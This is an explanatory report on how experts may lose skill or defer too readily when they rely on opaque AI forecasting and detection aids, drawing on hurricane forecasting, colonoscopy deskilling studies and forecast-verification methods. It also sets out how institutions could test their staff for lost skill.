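# Loss of Expert Skill under Reliance on Opaque Forecasting Models, and the Risks for Institutions

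## Background: experts, models and forecasts that cannot be inspected

Weather services, hospitals and other institutions increasingly give their experts a computer model's forecast before the experts make a decision. Many of the newer models are built by machine learning, in which a computer adjusts millions of numbers until the model reproduces past data well. These models are often very accurate, but nobody can readily interpret those numbers as reasons for a forecast. The experts are still responsible for the decision, and those who rely on a good model for years may become less able to decide without it.

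In October 2026, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami had conflicting forecasts for a storm that did not yet have a name. The older models, which calculate the weather from physical equations, mostly predicted that a weaker storm would come ashore further west, toward southeastern Louisiana, and their forecasts kept changing. A machine-learning model from Google DeepMind predicted that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the specialists followed DeepMind's model closely and forecast a Category 2 hurricane from their first advisory. The storm, by then named Isaias, came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, as a Category 2 hurricane.

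The specialists got Isaias's track right without knowing why the model was right. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," the meteorologist Michael Lowry said of AI models in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, and the same was true of the misses. The specialists did know that DeepMind's model had beaten the centre's own track forecasts at most lead times for two seasons running, according to figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). They also knew something about the training data, since the centre had worked with Google to train the model on its own storm records. These were good reasons to trust the model in general, but they weren't specific to Isaias. The model also did worse than the centre's blended forecast on that storm's strength, so even within one storm the right amount of trust depended on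 whether the question was about track or strength.

### How guidance becomes an official forecast

Meteorologists call a model's forecast *guidance*, and the expert's job is to turn it into the official forecast. The hurricane centre starts a new forecast every six hours and takes three hours to produce it. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011) sets out the timetable. A specialist first uses satellite, aircraft and other observations to work out the position of the storm's centre and the storm's strength, size and motion. After an hour, those values go to the computers that run the models. Guidance starts to arrive ten minutes later, a call with other weather offices and the military follows at two hours, and the advisory is due at three.

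The biggest physics-based models are too slow for the forecast deadline. The noon run of the US global model finishes about an hour after the forecast has gone out, so the specialists take the previous run and shift it to match the storm's observed position and strength, as the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* explains. They often start from a *consensus*, an average of several models, because it is generally more accurate than the individual models.

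Averaging fails when the models predict completely different outcomes. If one model predicts a landfall in Louisiana and another predicts one in Florida, the average is a landfall in Alabama, which no model predicted. The specialist can then drop the models that look wrong, but only after working out why the forecasts differ, which Berg and Brown call very difficult. This is even harder when the specialist cannot see the reasons behind one of the forecasts.

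The last official forecast also influences the new one. Specialists change the forecast in small steps, because swinging one way and then back damages their credibility. When the guidance for Hurricane Dennis jumped toward New Orleans, they moved their track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours later the guidance had shifted back to around their track, which turned out to be very close to the one Dennis took.

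In its published discussions of Iselle, a weakening Pacific storm in August 2026, the National Hurricane Center put its forecast track between a bias-corrected consensus called HCCA and the mean of DeepMind's *ensemble*, a set of runs with slightly different conditions. Six hours later it moved the track again, this time closest to DeepMind's mean.

### Physics-based and learned models

A physics-based model begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, treats the air as a fluid and solves the equations for its motion forward in time. Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung, writing in Eos in 2025, describe the rest: simplified estimates stand in for processes that the fluid equations miss, and the whole calculation needs some of the most powerful computers in the world. A learned model begins with the same kind of estimate. In place of the equations it applies relationships that training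 extracted from decades of past weather, and a run takes minutes. (The past weather mostly comes from *reanalysis*, a reconstruction that physics-based models help to produce, so the learned models are less independent of the old ones than they look.)

The two kinds of model use different methods, so they make different errors. Wallace Hogsett, the hurricane centre's science officer, considers this an advantage because using both gives forecasters a better idea of the range of possible outcomes (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*).

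Opaque models make it harder to find out why a forecast was wrong. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the European weather centre's model predicted that the storm would turn into the US coast, and the American model did not. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet* recounts how forecasters examined both models and found that the European one represented Sandy's spin better. If they had examined GraphCast, a learned model that DeepMind released in 2023, they would have found tens of millions of parameters and no part labelled "spin". Physics-based models are hardly transparent in the ordinary sense, since no one follows their billions of calculations, but their parts represent things that meteorologists have names for.

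### Where opacity comes from

An *opaque model* is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to forecast. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of this opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state hides how the system works. The second is the user's lack of training, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is scale, because a learned model optimises over so many dimensions at once that its workings do not fit the way people reason. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that a model may have too many weights and connections for even competent readers to work through, though they could understand such a model in principle.

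Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests open-source rules to counter secrecy, and education and independent advisers to make up for lack of training. For models too large to understand, it suggests simpler ones that people can read, though these may forecast less well. A meteorologist can help a county emergency manager who lacks the training to follow a physics-based model, but is not much help with a neural network, because its scale makes it hard for experts to follow too.

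Publishing a model ends the secrecy around it but does not explain its individual forecasts. In August 2026, Google announced in *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) that it was open-sourcing a version of its cyclone model. Outside researchers can now run that version themselves, which is valuable, but having the parameters does not show a forecaster why tonight's run turns the storm north.

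GraphCast gives a better idea of how much full access to a model can reveal, because its parameters have been public for years and researchers have studied its internal activity. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and reports features that match recognisable physical phenomena. It leaves the question of how those features combine into a forecast to later work. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) is more doubtful. It reports that altering a tropical-cyclone feature changes the model's hurricanes in a coherent way, but cautions that the features may depend on the model's design and on the weather regime, which would make them poor scientific variables.

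Knowing the training data, as the hurricane centre does, helps somewhat. The specialists knew that the model had learned from good records of storm strength, which earlier AI models had not. But a list of the training data does not answer either of two questions that *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes, following the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. Experts may be unable to say how the training data produced a model's parameters, and they may also be unable to say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input.

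### Five ways for reliance to go wrong

A forecasting model may place a storm's landfall a hundred miles too far west, and the office using it may issue an official forecast with the same error. Several different failures could cause this, and people often confuse them.

A forecaster may miss a model's mistake because of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through disuse. The forecaster spent years locating storm centres and drawing tracks from raw observations, but has hardly done so since the model arrived and no longer does it well enough to notice the mistake. A colleague who joined last year and never drew a track without the model has not lost the skill but never learned it, which is called *failure to acquire skill* (some writers say "never-skilling"). Comparing work from before and after the model arrived will not detect this, because the colleague joined after it arrived. Meteorologists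 have worried about something similar since Leonard Snellman's warning in 1977, and medical researchers have looked for deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

*Automation bias* means following an aid's wrong advice or missing what the aid fails to flag. It can occur without any loss of skill. Here the forecaster draws a good track further east, sees that the model's track differs, and discards the good one.

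*Complacency* is reduced attention to a system that has worked well for a long time. For example, after the model has performed well for two seasons, the forecaster stops opening the aircraft reports. This habit does no visible harm on most nights, because the model is right. Complacency can therefore be present for months before any error occurs, whereas automation bias shows up only when the model is wrong.

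*Loss of awareness of the current situation* can happen within one shift. For example, the model feed fails at midnight. The forecaster knows how to analyse a storm but has spent the evening on model output and missed that the storm's centre re-formed to the east two hours ago. Half an hour with the satellite pictures would have prevented this, but more training would not have.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

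*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how these failures make one another worse, predates all of the learned models. It is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Its core argument has three steps.

1. Automation takes over the work that designers know how to automate, which is largely the routine part. The operator keeps what is left over: watching the system, and taking control when it fails.
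2. The routine work was what kept the operator able. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they build up this kind of knowledge only by trying things and seeing how they turn out. After long enough spent watching, an experienced operator may be an inexperienced one.
3. The operator has to step in when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. That takes more skill than an ordinary day does, and the operator now has less.

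Bainbridge thought that operators could not effectively monitor a computer running a plant. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A worse problem is that the plant uses a computer because it does the job better than the operator, who therefore has no clear standard for judging its decisions. The operator can ask only whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She argued that if a person must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient. Opaque models do not meet this condition, because forecasters who disagree with one cannot trace its reasoning to find where it differs from their own.

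Not all of this applies to forecasting. A plant operator may have only seconds to act, while a hurricane specialist has three hours and several other models, still analyses the observations at the start of every cycle, and learns within days how accurate the forecast was. Bainbridge's paper also bases its argument on other people's experiments, and it expressed only "some concern" about the point that matters most for institutions, which is that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, and later generations could not be expected to have those skills. A forecast office whose senior staff all learned the job before 2025 is in much the same position. The argument also implies that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training people.

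### Measuring accuracy

When nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a forecast, people have to rely more on the record of past forecasts. *Forecast verification* compares those forecasts with what happened. For hurricanes, the National Hurricane Center defines track error as the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the position in its own post-storm analysis. It defines intensity error as the absolute difference between the forecast and analyzed wind speeds.

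*Root-mean-square error* squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so that big misses count for more. Errors of 10, 10 and 40 knots have a plain average of 20 knots and a root-mean-square error of about 24.5. The choice of error measure affects what a learned model forecasts, because training adjusts the model to minimise that error. Suppose 40 mm of rain falls on one town and none on the next. A forecast that puts the right storm over the wrong town is out by 40 mm twice, so its root-mean-square error is 40 mm. A forecast of 20 mm for both towns has an error of only 20 mm, although neither town had that amount of rain. The Royal Statistical Society's *Artificial Intelligence in weather forecasting* describes this "double-penalty effect" and the bias toward over-smooth forecasts that it can produce in AI models.

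Probability forecasts are well *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The same idea applies to ensembles. If 10 of 50 runs bring a storm to a stretch of coast, a storm should arrive there in about one in five such cases. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) includes calibration among its tests of AI cyclone ensembles.

Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but no use to anyone. The *Brier score* can distinguish this forecaster from an equally calibrated but more useful one. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Saying "30%" every day scores 0.21 on average. If a second forecaster gives a 0%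 chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half, and it rains on none of the first half and 60% of the second, that forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12.

A *skill score* expresses such a difference as an improvement on a reference forecast. It is 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the reference's error. The second forecaster's skill relative to the first is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or about 43%. For hurricane tracks the usual reference is CLIPER5, a simple statistical formula that predicts a storm's track from its recent motion, position and strength, the date, and the behaviour of past storms.

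A skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast used. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs) reports preliminary 2025 figures in which five-day track error averaged 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the US global model. DeepMind's skill relative to the US model was therefore 1 − 165/360, or about 54%, but the US model had a bad year. A score is negative when a forecast does worse than its reference, as the European centre's AI model did on hurricane intensity in 2025 when compared with simple climatology, according to Local 10.

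The *gain over guidance* is the accuracy that the expert added, measured by scoring the official forecast with the model's own forecast as the reference. For hurricane tracks in 2025 and the first part of 2026, the centre's gain over DeepMind's model was negative at most lead times. Some of this shortfall may be deliberate, since the specialists give up a little accuracy to keep the forecast steady from one advisory to the next.

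## How to tell whether experts have lost skill

The hurricane centre's negative gain over DeepMind's model may mean only that the model has overtaken its specialists, not that they have got worse at forecasting. To find out whether they have lost skill, the centre would need to test them without the guidance and compare the results with how well the same people forecast before it was introduced. It would also need a comparison group of similar forecasters who worked without the guidance over the same period, because a season of unusually difficult storms makes everyone's forecasts less accurate.

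Showing deskilling requires measuring how experts perform without the aid, both before and after they have used it, and comparing them with a group that has not used it. Without the earlier test, an expert who has declined looks the same as one who was never very good. The comparison group is needed because other changes over the same period could be mistaken for effects of the aid. To find out whether newcomers are failing to acquire skill, the centre would have to compare them with people who reached the same stage of training without the aid.

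Few studies of working experts come close to this standard. The most direct evidence is about doctors who perform colonoscopies, and the three main studies of them all lack a comparison group.

### Aided scores and self-ratings

A hospital needs to know how well its doctors perform with the aid, but measuring this does not show how much of the result comes from the doctors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a person may do better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and that a single measurement with the tool switched on cannot reveal this.

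A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives an idea of how much aided scores can overstate unaided skill. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help gave 0.22 fewer correct answers a minute in the last phase than in the middle one. Those who never asked gave 0.15 more, because they were still improving. In the last phase, those who had asked for help averaged 3.42 correct answers a minute, and those who hadn't averaged 3.86. The AI may not have caused all of that gap, since people chose whether to ask and weaker solvers may have asked more.

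Scores achieved with AI can even rank people in the wrong order of unaided skill. Among the 97 people in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), those who scored higher with AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of about −0.3).

In the same experiment, people who had used AI rated their success in the unaided round higher than people who had never had it, although they did not reliably do better. Within each group, higher ratings went with higher scores, at a correlation of about 0.4. A manager could therefore use self-ratings to find out who on a team is struggling, but they are a poor way to find out whether the whole team has lost skill. Surveys of worry are weaker evidence still, because they measure only how many people fear losing skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites one in which 77% of US physicians feared losing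 skills through over-reliance on AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

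In November and December 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI aid that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the aid arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the aid arrived, to give people time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

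Before the aid arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, with the aid switched off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a comment published alongside the study, in which Ahmad of University College London called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

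Two of the centres account for most of the fall. The published counts imply that the rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one and from 29.4% to 21.0% at the second. The other two started at about 22% and fell by roughly one and four percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the fall could partly be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without an aid.

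Some papers wrongly describe the study as a randomised experiment. *Brainrot* (2026), for example, states that the researchers randomly assigned colonoscopies to compare quality before and after exposure to AI. The centres did take part in a randomised trial, in which the aid came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, but it began only after the aid was introduced. The trial allows a fair comparison between aided and unaided colonoscopies in the second period (25.3% and 22.4%), which helps to show whether the aid works. The claim about skill depends on comparing the second period with the first, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all of the unaided patients in the second period had been part of the random assignment.

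### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have left doctors more tired or short of time. This is possible, but the figures exclude screening colonoscopies. If those had filled some of the same hours before January, the total workload may have risen much less.

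The suspension also changed the mix of patients. After the aid was introduced, their median age was 59 rather than 62, and 45% were men rather than 38%. More men should have raised the detection rate and younger patients should have lowered it, since patients over 60 had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they could not adjust for unrecorded information, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of the patients before and 40% after. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

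Reduced effort could also look like lost skill. Endoscopists do most of their searching while they withdraw the camera, and the Polish records do not include how long this took. An endoscopist who hurries will find fewer adenomas even if they can recognise them as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues explain their result mostly by effort, suggesting that people who come to rely on an aid may be less motivated and less focused without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments outside medicine in which people who had been solving problems with AI gave up on more problems and solved fewer than a control group once the AI was removed, although uneven drop-out may have exaggerated the difference.

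Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The study's data support him, because the endoscopists kept practising without the aid. They did 648 colonoscopies without it in the second period, nearly half of that period's total, compared with 795 before. Three months of slightly less practice is unlikely to make anyone forget what an adenoma looks like, but it is long enough to get into the habit of waiting for the aid to mark one on the screen.

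The study may still show a real loss of skill, even though its other measures did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports the criticism that a real loss should have shown up in those measures too. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, which is so few that the study could easily have missed a decline.

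The journal published letters about the study in December 2025. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who get reliable prompts may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skill it needs when the aid is off. The Polish results do not show much benefit from any such shift. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the aid on, compared with 28.4% before it arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant and the change in patients also affects it. The Polish researchers replied that their study was designed to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter, and asked for trials designed with close attention to control conditions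 and changes over time.

Reviewers have been similarly cautious. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the comparison does not separate the effect of AI exposure from other changes over time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding. Sánchez recommends that hospitals measure performance both with and without the aid.

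### Evidence from Japan and Norway

A hospital in Yokohama put an AI aid in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers the results from January 2021 to December 2023. It compares 2,356 colonoscopies done with the aid to 2,356 done without it, matched by patients' age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation. Endoscopists found adenomas in 40.5% of colonoscopies with the aid and 32.4% without, according to a conference report on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025).

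To see whether skill was changing, the researchers calculated a *cumulative sum* from the unaided colonoscopies, which is a running tally of successes and failures against a set standard. When the tally is plotted, a lasting change in performance changes the slope of the line. Endoscopists whose detection rate was at least 25% before they had the aid learned faster and stayed above the standard. Those below 25% showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists and that detection without the aid did not decline in either group.

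This is reassuring, but matching the patients did not create a comparison group of doctors. All of the endoscopists worked both with and without the aid, so nobody knows how much they would have improved over three years if the hospital had never bought it. Ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss. A tally against a fixed standard can also miss a decline in someone who started well above it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered one hospital and that developers of the aid were among its authors. (The editorial also gets the Polish study wrong. It attributes the decline there especially to less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.)

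In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, the Oxford doctors Henry and East (2026) pointed out that in the Japanese data, the group without the aid had higher detection rates for large adenomas, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (the most abnormal cells short of cancer) and invasive cancers. They suggested that the aid might distract endoscopists with trivial growths.

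The Japanese team's answer, *Reply to Henry and East*, gives the rates for high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without the aid and 3.0% with it, and for cancers as 1.8% and 0.7%. It attributes the differences to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients, since the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, large enough to see without an aid. But the reply's counts do not match those percentages if the denominator is patients. There were 79 high-grade adenomas without the aid and 72 with it, or 3.4% and 3.1% of the 2,356 patients in each group. The published percentages look more like shares of all the growths found, and the aid adds many small growths to that total. The gap in cancers, 31 without the aid and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the effect of having the aid on and is not evidence about what endoscopists can do with it off.

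A Norwegian trial came closer to testing for a lasting loss, because the researchers took the aid away again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an aid, then with one, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm, which can be counted without a laboratory result. The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the aid, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

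A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a sizeable one. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors may also never have come to depend on the aid, since it had no measurable effect on their performance while it was on.

### What could reconcile the results

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
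|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked unaided after the aid arrived | On days when it was off | In rooms that did not have it | After the clinics removed it |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No significant change |
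| Comparison group of doctors without the aid | None | None | None |

Pedersen and colleagues think that timing explains the difference between Norway and Poland. The Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the decline in Poland could be an effect that ends once people stop using the aid. This would only partly reassure an institution, because when an aid fails without warning, people are still in the habit of using it.

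Timing does not explain why endoscopists in Japan did not decline, since they also moved back and forth between aided and unaided work. Their performance may have dipped in the first few months and then recovered, which a three-year learning curve might not reveal. Or much of the Polish fall may have come from the change in patients. It seems most likely that the different patients explain some of the fall and a real but reversible drop in vigilance explains some of the rest. Nobody has shown that experienced endoscopists lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies and on the Japanese conference report, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

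### Which skills fade first

Aviation researchers have studied longer and heavier reliance on automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual control had held up better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Margondai and colleagues list the weaker skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and add that automation increased mind-wandering. A simulator test like this is better at showing which skills are weaker than at showing how far they have declined, because measuring the decline requires a score from before the pilot began relying on automation.

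According to Gan and Gan's summary, Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that unused skill fades faster at cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than at physical ones. A test that checks only physical technique could therefore miss a loss of cognitive skill. An endoscopist who still handles the instrument smoothly, or a forecaster who still draws a neat track on the map, may have lost some of the judgement behind it. Forecasting is almost entirely cognitive, so on this evidence it should be among the more vulnerable skills.

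Earlier technologies also give some reason to expect little loss. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used everyday digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. Few people now think that writing made anyone less intelligent, though Plato worried about its effect on memory.

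These findings should make people sceptical of claims that AI causes general mental decline, but they are less relevant to whether a particular expert can still do a particular job. Someone may stay mentally sharp into old age and still be unable to find the way across town without satellite navigation. Margondai and colleagues also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Older people in good cognitive health may also be more likely to take up new technology in the first place. Margondai and colleagues conclude that whether generative AI differs from earlier tools remains an open question. It is also an open question for forecasting models, and an institution can answer it only by testing its own people.

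### How many cases a test needs

Most institutions would begin with their routine records, but these can rarely show whether one person has declined. Suppose an endoscopist's true detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as the group's rate did in Poland. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Here the part in square brackets is 0.203 + 0.174 = 0.377, the squared difference is 0.0036, and n comes to about 820 colonoscopies in each period.

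The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months before the aid arrived. At that pace, each would need almost five years of records from before the aid and another five years of unaided work afterwards. With 100 cases in each period, the Norwegian trial's target, a test could reliably detect only a fall to about 13% or lower, less than half the original rate.

The Norwegian results show how misleading individual records can be. One experienced endoscopist's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, a bigger drop than the Polish average, on more than 200 colonoscopies in each phase. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference that large, up or down, in about one of every 13 endoscopists, and the trial had 13. A manager who confronted this doctor about deskilling might well have been reacting to chance variation.

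Pooling everyone's cases solves part of the problem, but adding a comparison group increases the number needed, because the test must then show that one group fell further than the other, and both groups' results are uncertain. If the comparison group stays at 28.4%, detecting the same six-point fall takes about 1,700 cases per group in each period, or around 6,800 in all. Few hospitals could collect that many on their own, and the number needed is actually higher because cases from the same doctor resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones.

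### Test sets with known answers

Testing experts on past cases with known answers requires far fewer cases than using routine records. Routine records include many patients who have no adenoma, and usually nobody knows when an endoscopist misses one that is there. In a test set, every lesion is recorded as found or missed. Suppose an endoscopist normally spots 80% of the lesions in a set of video clips. A decline in proportion to the Polish one would reduce this to about 63%, and by the same formula, a test with around 110 lesions on each occasion would detect it. One person could do that in a few sittings. Everyone can also see the same cases, so differences between patients no longer matter.

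The set must include cases without errors, because people can catch more errors just by raising the alarm more often. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, when reviewers go from raising false alarms on 5% of sound cases to 20%, the share of errors they catch rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no change in skill. Counting both hits and false alarms makes it possible to measure the ability to tell sound cases from flawed ones separately from the willingness to object.

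The same set can reveal automation bias if it includes cases in which the aid is wrong. Experts judge these cases with the aid and, at another time, without it. An expert who gets them right alone but wrong with the aid has kept the skill but is deferring to the aid. An expert who gets them wrong both times may have lost the skill or never had it, and an earlier score would show which.

People usually try harder when they know they are being tested, so test scores are closer to their best performance than to their usual performance. This makes the scores useful alongside routine records. If test scores hold steady while unaided detection in the clinic falls, the likely causes are effort, habits or different patients. If both fall, lost skill becomes much more plausible. Tests that use video clips leave out part of the job, because the endoscopist does not control the camera. Forecasters can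 be tested on past storms using only the data available at the time, preferably obscure storms, because experienced forecasters will remember where the famous ones went.

An institution that is about to introduce an aid could run a reasonable test in five steps:

1. Choose the parts of the job that would matter most if the aid failed, and give priority to judgement over routine handling.
2. Test everyone on those parts without the aid before it arrives.
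3. Draw lots to decide which teams get the aid first. The teams still waiting are the comparison group.
4. Test everyone again after several months, on new cases of similar difficulty, and record how long they take.
5. Have anyone whose score has fallen work without the aid for a few weeks, then test them once more. A quick recovery suggests a change of habit, and a slow one suggests lost skill.

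Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor spends one period with the aid and another without it. These trials need fewer people, but they can underestimate the loss of skill, because doctors who lose skill while they have the aid carry that loss into the period without it. Introducing the aid to teams at different times avoids this problem, because the teams still waiting have not yet used it.

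Many institutions adopted their aid without first testing their experts. They cannot recover that baseline, although some, such as weather services, have old records of unaided work that are a close substitute. They can still test their experts now, compare them with experts at institutions that have not adopted the aid, and keep the scores as a baseline for the next model.

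## What fifty years of weather forecasting show

Weather forecasters have worked with improving models since the late 1950s, much longer than endoscopists have had AI aids, and their employers have kept records of forecast accuracy. These records show fairly well how much forecasters add to the models' guidance. They are much less useful for estimating how well the same forecasters could do without that guidance, and so for judging whether years of relying on it have eroded their skill.

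### Snellman's warning

In January 1977 Leonard Snellman, a scientist at the US National Weather Service, told a meeting of the American Meteorological Society that forecasters were showing signs of "meteorological cancer". *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) describes a forecaster who comes to work, accepts the computer's guidance, puts it into words and goes home without using any knowledge of meteorology.

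Forecasters' guidance at the time came from physics-based models and from *Model Output Statistics* (MOS), regression equations that turned the models' output into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain at a station. Anyone with some statistics can read a regression equation, so forecasters can evidently stop thinking for themselves even when the guidance is not opaque. Snellman put much of the blame on incentives. Forecasters who departed from the guidance usually faced criticism when they were wrong but seldom earned praise when they were right. He also wanted forecasters to be able to call up the values behind each MOS forecast and judge those as well as the result, but a neural network has no comparable short list of values to check.

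Some managers wanted forecasters to work only on the first few hours of each forecast and leave the rest to the guidance. Snellman expected that if weather services pushed people out of much of the process in this way, or failed to keep them motivated, the cancer would spread rapidly and the quality of the final forecasts would "suffer significantly". If they kept people involved at every lead time, he expected the forecasts to improve along with the guidance, and he drew a graph showing them improving until 1990.

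Snellman's evidence that a decline had already begun was weak. The national centre's 30-hour charts had improved greatly after 1958, when numerical guidance first arrived in time for forecasters to use it, but they stopped improving after 1969. He thought that the models had stopped improving and that forecasters had also begun to contribute less, but he could not separate the two effects. In Chicago, forecast scores had slipped for six years and then recovered for two, which he admitted proved little.

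### What a league table did

Snellman had better evidence from a scheme that his region began in December 1975. Each week, staff calculated how much each of nine forecast offices had improved on MOS's rain probabilities, and sent all the offices a ranked table. Over the first winter, the forecasters' Brier score averaged 0.098 and MOS's averaged 0.111, an improvement of 11.9%. The improvement was 18.7% for the first 12 hours of the forecast, 10.7% for the next 12 and 7.3% for the 12 after that. San Francisco had the largest gain, more than a fifth, which Snellman attributed partly to the animated satellite pictures its forecasters had.

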